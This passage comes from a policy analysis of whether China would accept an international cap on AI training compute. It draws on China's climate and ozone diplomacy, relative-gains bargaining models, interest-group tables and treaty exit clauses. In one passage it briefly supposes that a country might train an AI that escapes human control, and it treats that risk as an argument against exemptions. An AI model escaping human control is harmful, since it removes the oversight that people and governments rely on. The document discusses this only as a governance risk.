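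Solar manufacturers did not persuade China to make its first climate pledge. Before 2012 they exported over 80 per cent of their products, mainly to Europe, so they profited from other countries' climate policies. When the European Union began anti-dumping investigations that year, the Chinese government rescued the industry by creating a domestic market. Shen reports that China installed more than 10 gigawatts of solar power in 2013, nearly a quarter of the world's new grid-connected capacity. From then on, the manufacturers depended on Chinese policy and had good reason to defend it.

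The industry has since become too large for the government to ignore. Clean energy first exceeded 10 per cent of GDP in 2024, according to Carbon Brief's *Clean energy contributed a record 10% of China’s GDP in 2024* (2025). Its update, *Clean energy drove more than a third of China’s GDP growth* (2026), puts the 2025 share at 11.4 per cent, or 15.4 trillion yuan ($2.1 trillion), up from 7.3 per cent in 2022. Without these sectors, the economy would have grown by 3.5 per cent in 2025 instead of 5 per cent.

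Those totals include railways, nuclear power and the electricity grid. By the same figures, solar, batteries and electric vehicles alone accounted for about 7 per cent of GDP. Their output and investment more than doubled from 4.5 trillion yuan in 2022 to 9.6 trillion in 2025, long after China had promised a date for its emissions to peak.

The growth of China's clean energy industry has not made the country's climate promises much bolder. Myllyvirta and Schaepe argued in *Clean energy industry can double in value by 2035* that strong national targets would benefit the economy, but Beijing still chose a modest emissions target for 2035. It also set targets for new wind and solar capacity far below the current rate of construction. The industry's size makes a retreat expensive without necessarily making Beijing willing to bind itself further.

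### Coal, provinces and the planning agency

Coal is the main opposing interest. China started building 94.5 gigawatts of coal power in 2024, about 93 per cent of the world total. Van Schaik and colleagues note that provincial governments often have a stake in coal plants and the jobs they provide, which makes it harder for Beijing to phase the plants out. Large energy companies have their own channels to the top leadership, according to *China every day is a winding road* (2015).

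However, provinces do not always oppose climate policy. They also built huge wind and solar bases that exceeded the central government's plans, because those projects brought investment too. Shen found little conflict between coal and renewables because the same state-owned utilities invested in both and electricity demand was growing fast enough for both to expand. Provinces and utilities resist limits on construction more than they resist clean energy.

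The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's planning agency, took a leading role in climate policy in 1998. In 2007 it cited the country's reliance on coal as a reason to refuse mandatory emissions cuts. Yet *The Politics of Climate Policy in China* argues that putting the agency in charge of climate policy, and linking local officials' promotion to energy efficiency, changed what officials saw as their interests. An official in the NDRC's energy bureau told Shen that if renewables remained at 3 to 5 per cent of the energy mix, "nobody will treat you seriously".

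### Refrigerant makers and the value of a quota

The American companies Honeywell and DuPont had patents on newer coolants and supported limits on HFCs, which would increase demand for their substitutes. Chinese producers mostly made HFCs and had few comparable patents. There is little public evidence that they pressed Beijing to accept the Kigali phasedown, and they had more reason to fear it.

Producers found another way to profit once the limits were certain. Companies that sold R32 at a loss to win quotas secured a share of a market that newcomers could not easily enter. By the end of 2024 R32 cost around 40,000 yuan a tonne, about three times its price when companies were competing for quotas, and Juhua's annual profit roughly doubled that year. Producers thus gained from a limit on their own product without having a substitute to sell. Their profits can help sustain the phasedown, but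 they don't explain why China agreed to it in 2016.

### Who in China would gain or lose from a compute cap

Each group's interests in the table are inferences from its work, since none of these groups is known to have taken a public position on a compute cap. The table compares a low common ceiling on training runs, such as 10^24 FLOP, with a freeze on a country's total number of chips.

| Group | Low training ceiling | Freeze on total chips |
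|---|---|---|
| Chipmakers such as Huawei | Fewer orders for training clusters, but continued sales for running models | Largest loss, with sales limited to replacements |
| Model developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot | No larger models, but the same limit on stronger American rivals | Less computing for experiments and customers |
| Cloud companies such as Alibaba and Tencent | Small loss if demand for existing models keeps growing | No expansion, but higher prices for existing capacity |
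| Security agencies | No more powerful models of their own, but a limit on American ones | Inspectors in sensitive sites and a lasting American lead |
| Planning agency and provinces | Little effect on most data centres | Loss of investment projects |
| Foreign ministry | A leading role in the treaty | The same role, but a harder treaty to defend at home |

Some companies belong in several rows. Alibaba develops models, rents out computing and designs chips, so it could make up some of its losses from a training ceiling by selling more access to existing models. The state utilities were in a similar position when they invested in both coal and wind. A freeze on chips would hurt all of Alibaba's AI businesses, but would also protect its cloud business from new competitors, much as quotas protected Juhua.

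China already has a large interest in building more computing capacity. At a July 2026 press conference, the planning agency cited an estimate that a national computing network would attract 4 trillion yuan of new direct investment between 2026 and 2030, according to 信報's *AI法丨發改委:加快立法進程 應對AI衝擊經濟和就業*. That averages 800 billion yuan a year, or about 0.6 per cent of China's 2025 GDP. Clean energy attracted nine times that annual average in 2025, but computing is growing much faster. The agency said that China's AI computing capacity at the end of June was 2.8 times the level a year earlier.

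This growth is far above the 50 per cent a year used earlier to estimate the effect of a grace period. The official total shows how much planned construction a freeze would interrupt, but it may include many weaker chips, so China's stock of frontier chips may not be growing that fast.

The planning agency has a strong interest in that construction. It intends to spread AI across industry to create new sources of growth (China Daily, *Use of AI to expand across industries*, 2026). At the July press conference it praised the trillion-parameter models of DeepSeek and Moonshot (IT之家, carried by Sina Finance as *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程*, 2026). But it warned local governments not to rush into building computing centres. A chip limit that the agency could allocate among provinces would help it control wasteful projects, so it might oppose such a limit less strongly if China's share left room for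 growth.

The security agencies are the hardest to predict. They would dislike foreign inspectors, but they have reason to want a limit on American models that can find weaknesses in Chinese networks. Beijing's concern about Claude Mythos suggests that a serious cyberattack using AI could build support for a compute cap, somewhat as smog did for climate policy. It could equally persuade officials that China needs more powerful models of its own.

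### Is there an AI equivalent of the solar industry?

Developers of efficient models are the most obvious candidates to benefit from a compute cap. Chinese companies have had to train with fewer chips than their American rivals, so a common cap would reward a skill they already have. DeepSeek could sell its methods, or models that run cheaply, to customers who could no longer expect a larger American model.

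The comparison with solar power has limits. Climate policy created demand for solar panels because buyers needed another source of electricity when they burned less coal. Customers want efficient AI models even without a cap, and the companies that make them would usually prefer more chips as well. No climate treaty has penalised solar makers for producing better panels, but a compute treaty would have to lower its ceiling as algorithms improved, so every major advance would tighten the limit on the company that made it.

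Safety technology is closer to the solar case, because a treaty would create much of the demand. Data centres would need tamper-resistant meters, secure records of training runs and tests of finished models. Chinese companies could develop this technology and export it to other members, as Chinese solar makers first did with panels under European climate policy. China also has experience writing the technical rules for such a market. It has led the development of 78 international AI standards, according to Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026).

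The market would be small, however. If operators spent 1 per cent of the planned investment in China's computing network on compliance equipment, suppliers would receive about 8 billion yuan a year. The clean-energy sectors are nearly 2,000 times as large. Even if operators spent 10 per cent, the suppliers would have much less influence than the companies building the data centres. They are unlikely to bring China into a treaty, though they might defend one once it existed.

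China is more likely to accept a low training ceiling than a freeze on chips, because the ceiling would leave most of China's planned construction and commercial use untouched. It would appeal to Beijing mainly because it would restrain American developers. This is an inference about China's interests, and a leadership that saw large models as essential to national security could still reject the ceiling.

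### Signs that the balance is changing

The most useful sign that China's domestic interests favour a commitment would be a limit that China imposed on itself, as it did with energy intensity in 2006. China has no national AI law yet, but on 3 November 2026 an NDRC official promised faster work on a comprehensive one, along with safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reports that the official also promised legislation to "guarantee" (保障) data, computing power and algorithms. That wording suggests the government intends to secure the supply of computing power rather than restrict it.

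A rule in the draft law that developers need permission to train above a stated amount of compute, or a power to stop a training run, would give China a domestic limit that it could later offer abroad. A duty on provinces to provide more computing power would suggest that China's domestic interests weigh against such a commitment. General language about safety and human control would be weak evidence either way, because China has used it since 2023 while expanding its computing capacity.

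The incentives of the officials who enforce the law also matter. A regulator whose authority depended on licensing large training runs would have an interest in keeping the limit. If promotion depended on safety inspections as well as investment, local officials would have less reason to protect every data centre. New standards would be a stronger sign that domestic interests favour a commitment if they covered how to measure training compute or seal meters, especially if Chinese companies had begun to sell the equipment.

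Slower growth in computing would be another sign. If the official total rose by 20 per cent a year instead of nearly tripling, a limit would require much less sacrifice, as the emissions peak did after heavy industry slowed. A slowdown caused by weak demand would make a cap easier to accept, but a shortage caused by export controls would probably make Beijing more determined to catch up.

Diplomatic statements are less reliable. In October 2026 Foreign Minister Wang Yi told American visitors that China and the United States had the ability and the responsibility to develop and control AI together, according to a Caixin headline. That is encouraging, but it doesn't commit China to anything. Hostile statements can also mislead. The Warsaw walkout came a year before Xi announced a peaking date with Obama, and by then China's energy use was already growing more slowly.

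## Testing whether the climate precedent carries over

China claimed lighter duties in treaties about pollution. A compute cap would limit a source of military and economic power, and only a few countries have much compute. The table compares the two kinds of problem. Its last column is inference, because China has made no public claim about a compute cap.

| Difference | Climate and ozone | Compute | Effect on a Chinese claim to lighter duties |
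|---|---|---|---|
| Rivalry | Limits affect trade and growth | Limits also affect military rank | Matters more to China and is harder for Washington to grant |
| Countries that matter | Dozens | Two, plus the chip suppliers | More leverage, but a weaker claim to belong to a group |
| Past harm | Old emissions still warm the planet | Old training runs left the chips free | Weaker |
| Key inputs | China burns its own coal | The United States and its allies control the best chips | Different: a claim to access |
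| Speed | Decades | Months or a few years | Weaker as a claim to more time |
| Onset of harm | Each tonne adds a little | One training run might be enough | Much weaker for the training ceiling |
| Safe substitute | Other coolants, clean energy | Only a partial one | Weaker for delay, stronger for compensation |

### Rivalry and relative gains

Governments that compete for power may reject an agreement that benefits both of them if the other would benefit more. Political scientists call this a concern for relative gains. Joseph Grieco, an American scholar, put it into a formula in 1988, which Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, examines:

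value = own gain − k × (rival's gain − own gain)

The number k measures how much a government minds gaining less than the other country. Suppose a treaty with the same limits for both countries brings a gain of 5 to China and 8 to the United States, because it makes both safer but preserves part of the American lead. The treaty's worth to China is its own gain minus k times the difference of 3. At k = 1, the treaty is worth 5 − 3 = 2 to China. At k = 2, it is worth 5 − 6 = −1, so China refuses it despite the gain of 5.

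A looser limit for China could make the deal workable, but if the limit is too loose, the deal would no longer be acceptable to the United States. The next table assumes that k = 2 for both countries and that the United States loses one unit for each unit China gains.

| Terms | Gain to China | Gain to United States | Value to China | Value to United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same limit for both | 5 | 8 | −1 | 14 |
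| Slightly looser for China | 6 | 7 | 4 | 9 |
| Much looser for China | 8 | 5 | 14 | −1 |

At k = 2, both governments would accept any split that gives China between 5.2 and 7.8 of the 13 units. At k = 10, China's share would have to be between about 6.2 and 6.8. Stronger rivalry still allows differentiation, but the two sides' gains must be closer to equal. A large concession, such as a ten-year grace period, would probably push China's share outside this narrower range.

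Lieshout objects that Grieco ignored what would happen without a deal. Suppose that in an unrestricted race China would lose 3 and the United States would gain 1. At k = 2 the race is worth −11 to China, so China should accept the common limit, which is worth −1 to it. The race is worth 9 to the United States, the same as the slightly looser treaty, so it would have no reason to make even that small concession. If American export controls improve the US position in a race, they also reduce what the United States will concede to avoid one.

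*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) shows how looser terms for a trailing country could undermine a pause. In its model, the follower is six months behind the leader and gets 81 per cent of its initial progress from the leader's ideas. If both stop and the follower then cheats, it needs 12 months to catch up, because it has less to copy as the gap closes. A follower with as much compute as the leader needs only 4.4 months. The leader then has less time to discover it and respond, and deterring cheating takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

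With the payoffs Gan assumes, both countries would find the pause worth keeping until about month 19 in the original case, but never if they had equal compute. By the same formula, monitoring would have to cost at least 36 per cent less for both to find an equal-compute pause worth keeping even on the first day. Gan chose these payoffs for illustration, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than the number of months.

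The model also supports giving the follower a larger share of strategic control. Gan varies the share each country expects to have, both under the agreement and in a race. If the leader's share rises from 50 to 60 per cent, the follower has less to lose by cheating, and the pause lasts only until about month 3. If the leader's share falls to 45 per cent, the pause lasts until nearly month 26. A treaty cannot determine what China would win in a race, but it can give China equal votes and inspection rights. By this reasoning, those would be safer concessions than extra chips.

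### Two countries that matter most

A compute treaty needs far fewer countries at first than a climate treaty, which needs many large emitters. Each emitter can hope that the others will make the cuts. Chatham House, a British think tank, notes that the United States and China together outspend the rest of the world on AI. In *After Paris*, Perlo (2025) considers India, Russia and Brazil unlikely ever to matter as much to AI as they do to emissions.

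According to *A Theory of International Co-operation*, only a "small" number of countries can sustain full cooperation without an outside enforcer, though the limit may be below three for some problems and at least 200 for others. Agreements among all countries hold only when the gains from cooperating are small. The gains from avoiding an AI catastrophe could be very large, so in this theory a treaty between two powers has better prospects than one that depends on every country.

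Snidal's *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991) found that concerns about relative gains, meaning which country benefits more, impede cooperation between two countries but matter much less among several. Mosher's *Relative Gains Concerns* (2003) argues that the second finding rests on inaccurate assumptions. In Grieco, Powell and Snidal's *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (1993), Grieco similarly accuses Snidal of choosing assumptions that exclude the problem. This dispute is about larger groups, so it gives little reason to expect relative gains to matter less in a US-China treaty.

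Having only two main parties gives China more leverage, because a cap without it would achieve little. But it also removes the group on whose behalf China has usually claimed lighter duties. In the climate talks, China could present an exemption as something that well over a hundred developing countries needed, while in a treaty with only the United States it would be asking just for itself.

### Past harm and American control of chips

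The historical argument for lighter Chinese duties is weak for compute because past training runs do not use up room for later ones. China could instead argue that duties should depend on the danger each country poses now. Scher and Thiergart imagine a crisis in which an American company builds an AI able to do almost all remote work, while the United States holds about 80 per cent of the world's AI chips. China threatens war, and the two governments agree to let China check that American development is moving slowly.

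Most of the monitoring in this scenario falls on the United States, and China might receive older models or a share of the economic gains. The duties are very unequal, but not because of China's status as a developing country. A Chinese negotiator could use the same reasoning to ask for fewer inspections. The argument would weaken as China acquired more chips, so the lighter duty would be temporary.

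American control of chips also makes an exemption less valuable to China. Nobody could stop China from burning its own coal, so it benefited immediately from having no Kyoto target. A larger chip quota would be worth much less while China could neither buy nor make enough chips to fill it. Beijing would therefore have reason to ask Washington to lift its chip restrictions as well as allow China a higher limit.

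A demand for compensation for export controls would be a claim against a particular American policy, and China could make it even if it stopped calling itself a developing country. In their report for the World Internet Conference, Zeng and colleagues complain that export controls and "technological blockades" make countries less willing to cooperate on AI safety. They also write that the controls have not effectively stopped AI from spreading. A negotiator who wanted compensation would have to argue instead that the controls had held China back.

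The controls weaken China's bargaining position because the United States can restrain Chinese developers without a treaty. China has some leverage through rare earths, which the White House listed among its supply concerns after the May 2026 summit.

### Speed, sudden harm and substitutes

Environmental negotiators could begin with a general treaty and add limits later. Governments adopted an ozone convention without binding limits in 1985 and added limits through the Montreal Protocol two years later. For climate, 16 years passed between the 1992 convention and the start of Kyoto's first commitment period. Finke contrasts the slow, roughly linear loss of ozone with the exponential growth of AI, and argues that an AI treaty should impose restrictions from the start and leave the conditions for relaxing them until later.

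Speed also makes it harder to justify a long delay for China. Gan describes Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project under which the United States and China would pause frontier development in 2035 and resume in 2040. A ten-year grace period like the Montreal Protocol's would last twice as long as the pause, so the country that received it would never have to pause.

An exemption does more damage when the harm can come suddenly. If a country with 15 per cent of the world's emissions stays outside a treaty that halves everyone else's, the treaty still delivers 85 per cent of the intended cut. But if two countries are equally likely to train an AI that escapes human control, exempting one leaves half the risk in place, and more than half if that country speeds up while its rival waits. China would bear this risk along with everyone else, so it has its own reason not to want the exemption.

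The argument depends on Chinese leaders believing that such an accident is possible. Chatham House suggests that durable AI governance may emerge only after a crisis. Where the crisis began would affect China's claim to lighter terms. If an American model caused it, China could point to past harm, which it can't do now, and demand that the United States accept heavier duties. If a Chinese model caused it, any request for lighter terms would be very hard to defend.

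The Montreal Protocol also had the advantage of available substitutes. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists alternative technologies among the reasons the protocol worked, alongside scientific consensus and money for developing countries. A refrigerator factory could use a ten-year delay to switch to another coolant, but an AI laboratory has no safe way to produce a model the cap forbids, so more time would not help it comply.

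Existing models, which Scher and colleagues would let everyone keep using, are only a partial substitute for more powerful ones, which might have done more for medicine or growth. Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* notes the fear that limits could keep less developed countries from catching up. The lack of a full substitute thus weakens a Chinese case for delay but strengthens the case for sharing the benefits of permitted AI with poorer countries. Safety research can fill some of the gap during a pause. In Gan's example, cooperation stays worthwhile for about six and a half months longer if both countries verifiably increase their safety research.

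### A great power that is also a developing country

China wants the United States to treat it as an equal and also wants to keep its developing-country status. These aims conflict when a treaty links influence to duties. If China asks for a veto because it is one of two AI powers, it will struggle to argue that it is too poor or too far behind to take on the same duties as the United States.

In *China and the U.S. Agreed to 'Strategic Stability' in Beijing*, Zongyuan Zoe Liu of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, finds a similar tension in China's diplomacy. Liu compares the two governments' accounts of the May 2026 summit. The White House stressed trade deals and a relationship based on "fairness and reciprocity", while China stressed its core interests and the respect due to its system. Liu concludes that Xi welcomes recognition as Washington's main counterpart,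 but that Beijing wants "status without overextension" and would rather not take on the burden of enforcing a global order.

On this reading, China would ask for equal votes and lighter duties. That combination is plausible, since many organisations give members equal votes but charge them different amounts. But financial duties differ from safety duties. China could pay a smaller share of the inspection budget without endangering anyone, whereas a higher training ceiling would exempt one of the treaty's two managers from its central rule.

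China's position on nuclear weapons suggests how Beijing might claim both equality and a later duty to limit AI compute. In 2020, the United States pressed China to join arms talks with Russia. Fu Cong, then head of the Chinese foreign ministry's arms control department, replied that China would gladly take part if the United States reduced its arsenal to China's level. He based the refusal on the size of the arsenals and did not need to invoke China's status as a developing country. China could similarly ask the country with the most chips to cut first, though it has not done so.

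The nuclear argument is easier for a drafter to use than developing-country status because it includes a point at which the different treatment ends. Once the two countries' chip stocks are equal, China has no reason to wait. But Washington would have to give up most of its chips before China gave up any.

### How the forum could shape the claim

China would probably demand parity in a bilateral deal. Its reported AI commitments with the United States apply equally to both countries. Equal terms also let Xi present an agreement at home as recognition of China's rank.

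A joint announcement does not guarantee equal duties. In the 2014 climate announcement, the United States accepted a later and looser Chinese target because any Chinese commitment was new and American emissions were already falling. American negotiators would have much less reason to accept a later Chinese limit on compute.

China would be more likely to invoke common but differentiated responsibilities in a UN treaty, because it would need support from developing countries, which know the principle and have their own reasons to want it. Even if China did not need the principle, it would find it hard to tell the G77 that the principle should not apply to AI. Chinese diplomats could also draw on the expert report by Zeng and colleagues, which favours a framework centred on the UN.

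Negotiating in two stages could reduce the conflict. The United States and China would first agree on the training ceiling and inspections, without mentioning development status. A wider treaty would then extend the ceiling to other countries and cover access, training and money, where lighter terms for poorer members do little harm. But other governments might resent rules made without them. Liu reports that American allies already worry about being left out of deals between Washington and Beijing, and developing countries might have the same complaint about China.

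### Whether the United States would stay

China would also have to ask whether the United States would keep its side of a treaty. The American record on climate is poor.

| Agreement | American record | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kyoto Protocol | Signed in 1998; rejected in 2001, partly over China's exemption | Never joined |
| Paris Agreement | Joined in 2016, left in 2020, rejoined in 2021, left again in January 2026 | Outside |
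| 1992 climate convention | Ratified in 1992; gave notice of withdrawal in February 2026 | Still a party until 27 February 2027 |

The last date comes from the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026), the formal notice to other governments. EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026) confirms the exit was still due in mid-November. The US government sent no delegation to Antalya. Volcovici (2026), in *Absent officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31*, reports that American lawmakers and governors went anyway and promised that the US would rejoin the Paris Agreement. They were encouraged, Volcovici reports, by Democratic victories in that month's congressional elections.

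Senate approval would not guarantee that the United States stays in a compute treaty. The Senate approved the climate convention by 92 votes to 0 in 1992, and President Trump is leaving it without asking senators. According to Carbon Brief's *What Trump's US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean*, the mainstream legal view is that a president may do this, though the Supreme Court has never settled the question. Experts disagree about whether a later president could use the 1992 approval to rejoin. Congress passed a law in 2023 to stop a president from leaving NATO unilaterally. It could do the same for a compute treaty, but the courts might not uphold such a law.

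Other countries have carried on with climate policy despite the American exits. China's environment minister, Huang Runqiu, said in Brussels in June 2026 that the multilateral process would not stop or slow because some countries stayed out, the Thai news agency InfoQuest reports. This is weak evidence that China would keep to a compute cap after an American withdrawal. A country that keeps building solar panels still gets cheap power and an export industry, but if China kept limiting its models while American companies resumed training, it would fall further behind its main rival.

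Finke's July 2026 study of exit clauses shows how hard this problem is to solve through treaty design. No country has left the ozone treaties, which require a year's notice. The United States withdrew from the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 under a clause allowing exit for "extraordinary events". For an AI treaty, Finke recommends a five-year term, renewable for two years, and four months' notice for a country leaving early because of such events. Any five-year term includes at least one American presidential election.

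Finke chose a four-month notice period so that members could react if a country outside the treaty began to catch up. That period would help China much less if the United States left. Once free of the cap, Colossus 2 could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in under three days, while Horinger would need about five weeks. A longer notice period would give China more time to prepare, but it would also keep both countries under the cap for longer if an outsider began to catch up.

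Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outside country had a realistic chance of building frontier AI. Under the general law of treaties, a member could then normally leave only with the consent of all the other members. That would make leaving diplomatically harder, but it would not physically stop a government that controlled its own data centres. Some researchers have proposed chips that other members could disable by withholding a digital key. Finke assumes these will not be available, so reputation would be the great powers' main reason to keep their promises.

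The American record therefore gives China a reason unrelated to poverty or past emissions to ask for later or conditional duties. Beijing might want the United States to register and seal its chips first, or to deliver promised technology in advance. This is an inference. Washington could make the same demand because it distrusts China. Matching steps would serve both countries better than a delay for one. For instance, each country could put a tenth of its largest data centres under inspection and continue only after the other had done the same.

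### Why the climate record is still useful

Despite these differences, the climate precedent may still be a useful guide to compute, because much of what it shows concerns how China bargains, and China has bargained the same way over other subjects. In the WTO, where economic rank was at stake and the United States was the main opponent, China also defended its status while making concessions on particular obligations. The pattern is not limited to problems like carbon dioxide, so it may well reappear in talks about compute.

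A comparison can also be useful when the cases are not closely alike. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews how scholars compare AI with nuclear technology and finds that they often do so for purposes that do not depend on similarity. For example, a negotiator can learn from the climate annexes to write a rule for changing a country's category, even though chips are very different from coal. Perlo draws such a lesson from Kyoto, whose negotiators misjudged what American politicians would ratify.

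Governments also choose which precedents to invoke. If Chinese diplomats and the G77 invoke common but differentiated responsibilities, American negotiators will have to respond, even if the principle fits compute caps poorly.

The climate record is least useful for predicting how China would respond to a limit that affected its security. None of the environmental treaties required it to give up a military advantage or to trust a rival to do so. For the training ceiling, China's conduct in nuclear talks is probably the better guide, and its first objection to a draft would help show which precedent it was following. Careful wording might resolve an objection to being grouped with rich countries, which would resemble its climate diplomacy, but it would not satisfy a demand that the United States first cut its chips to the Chinese level.
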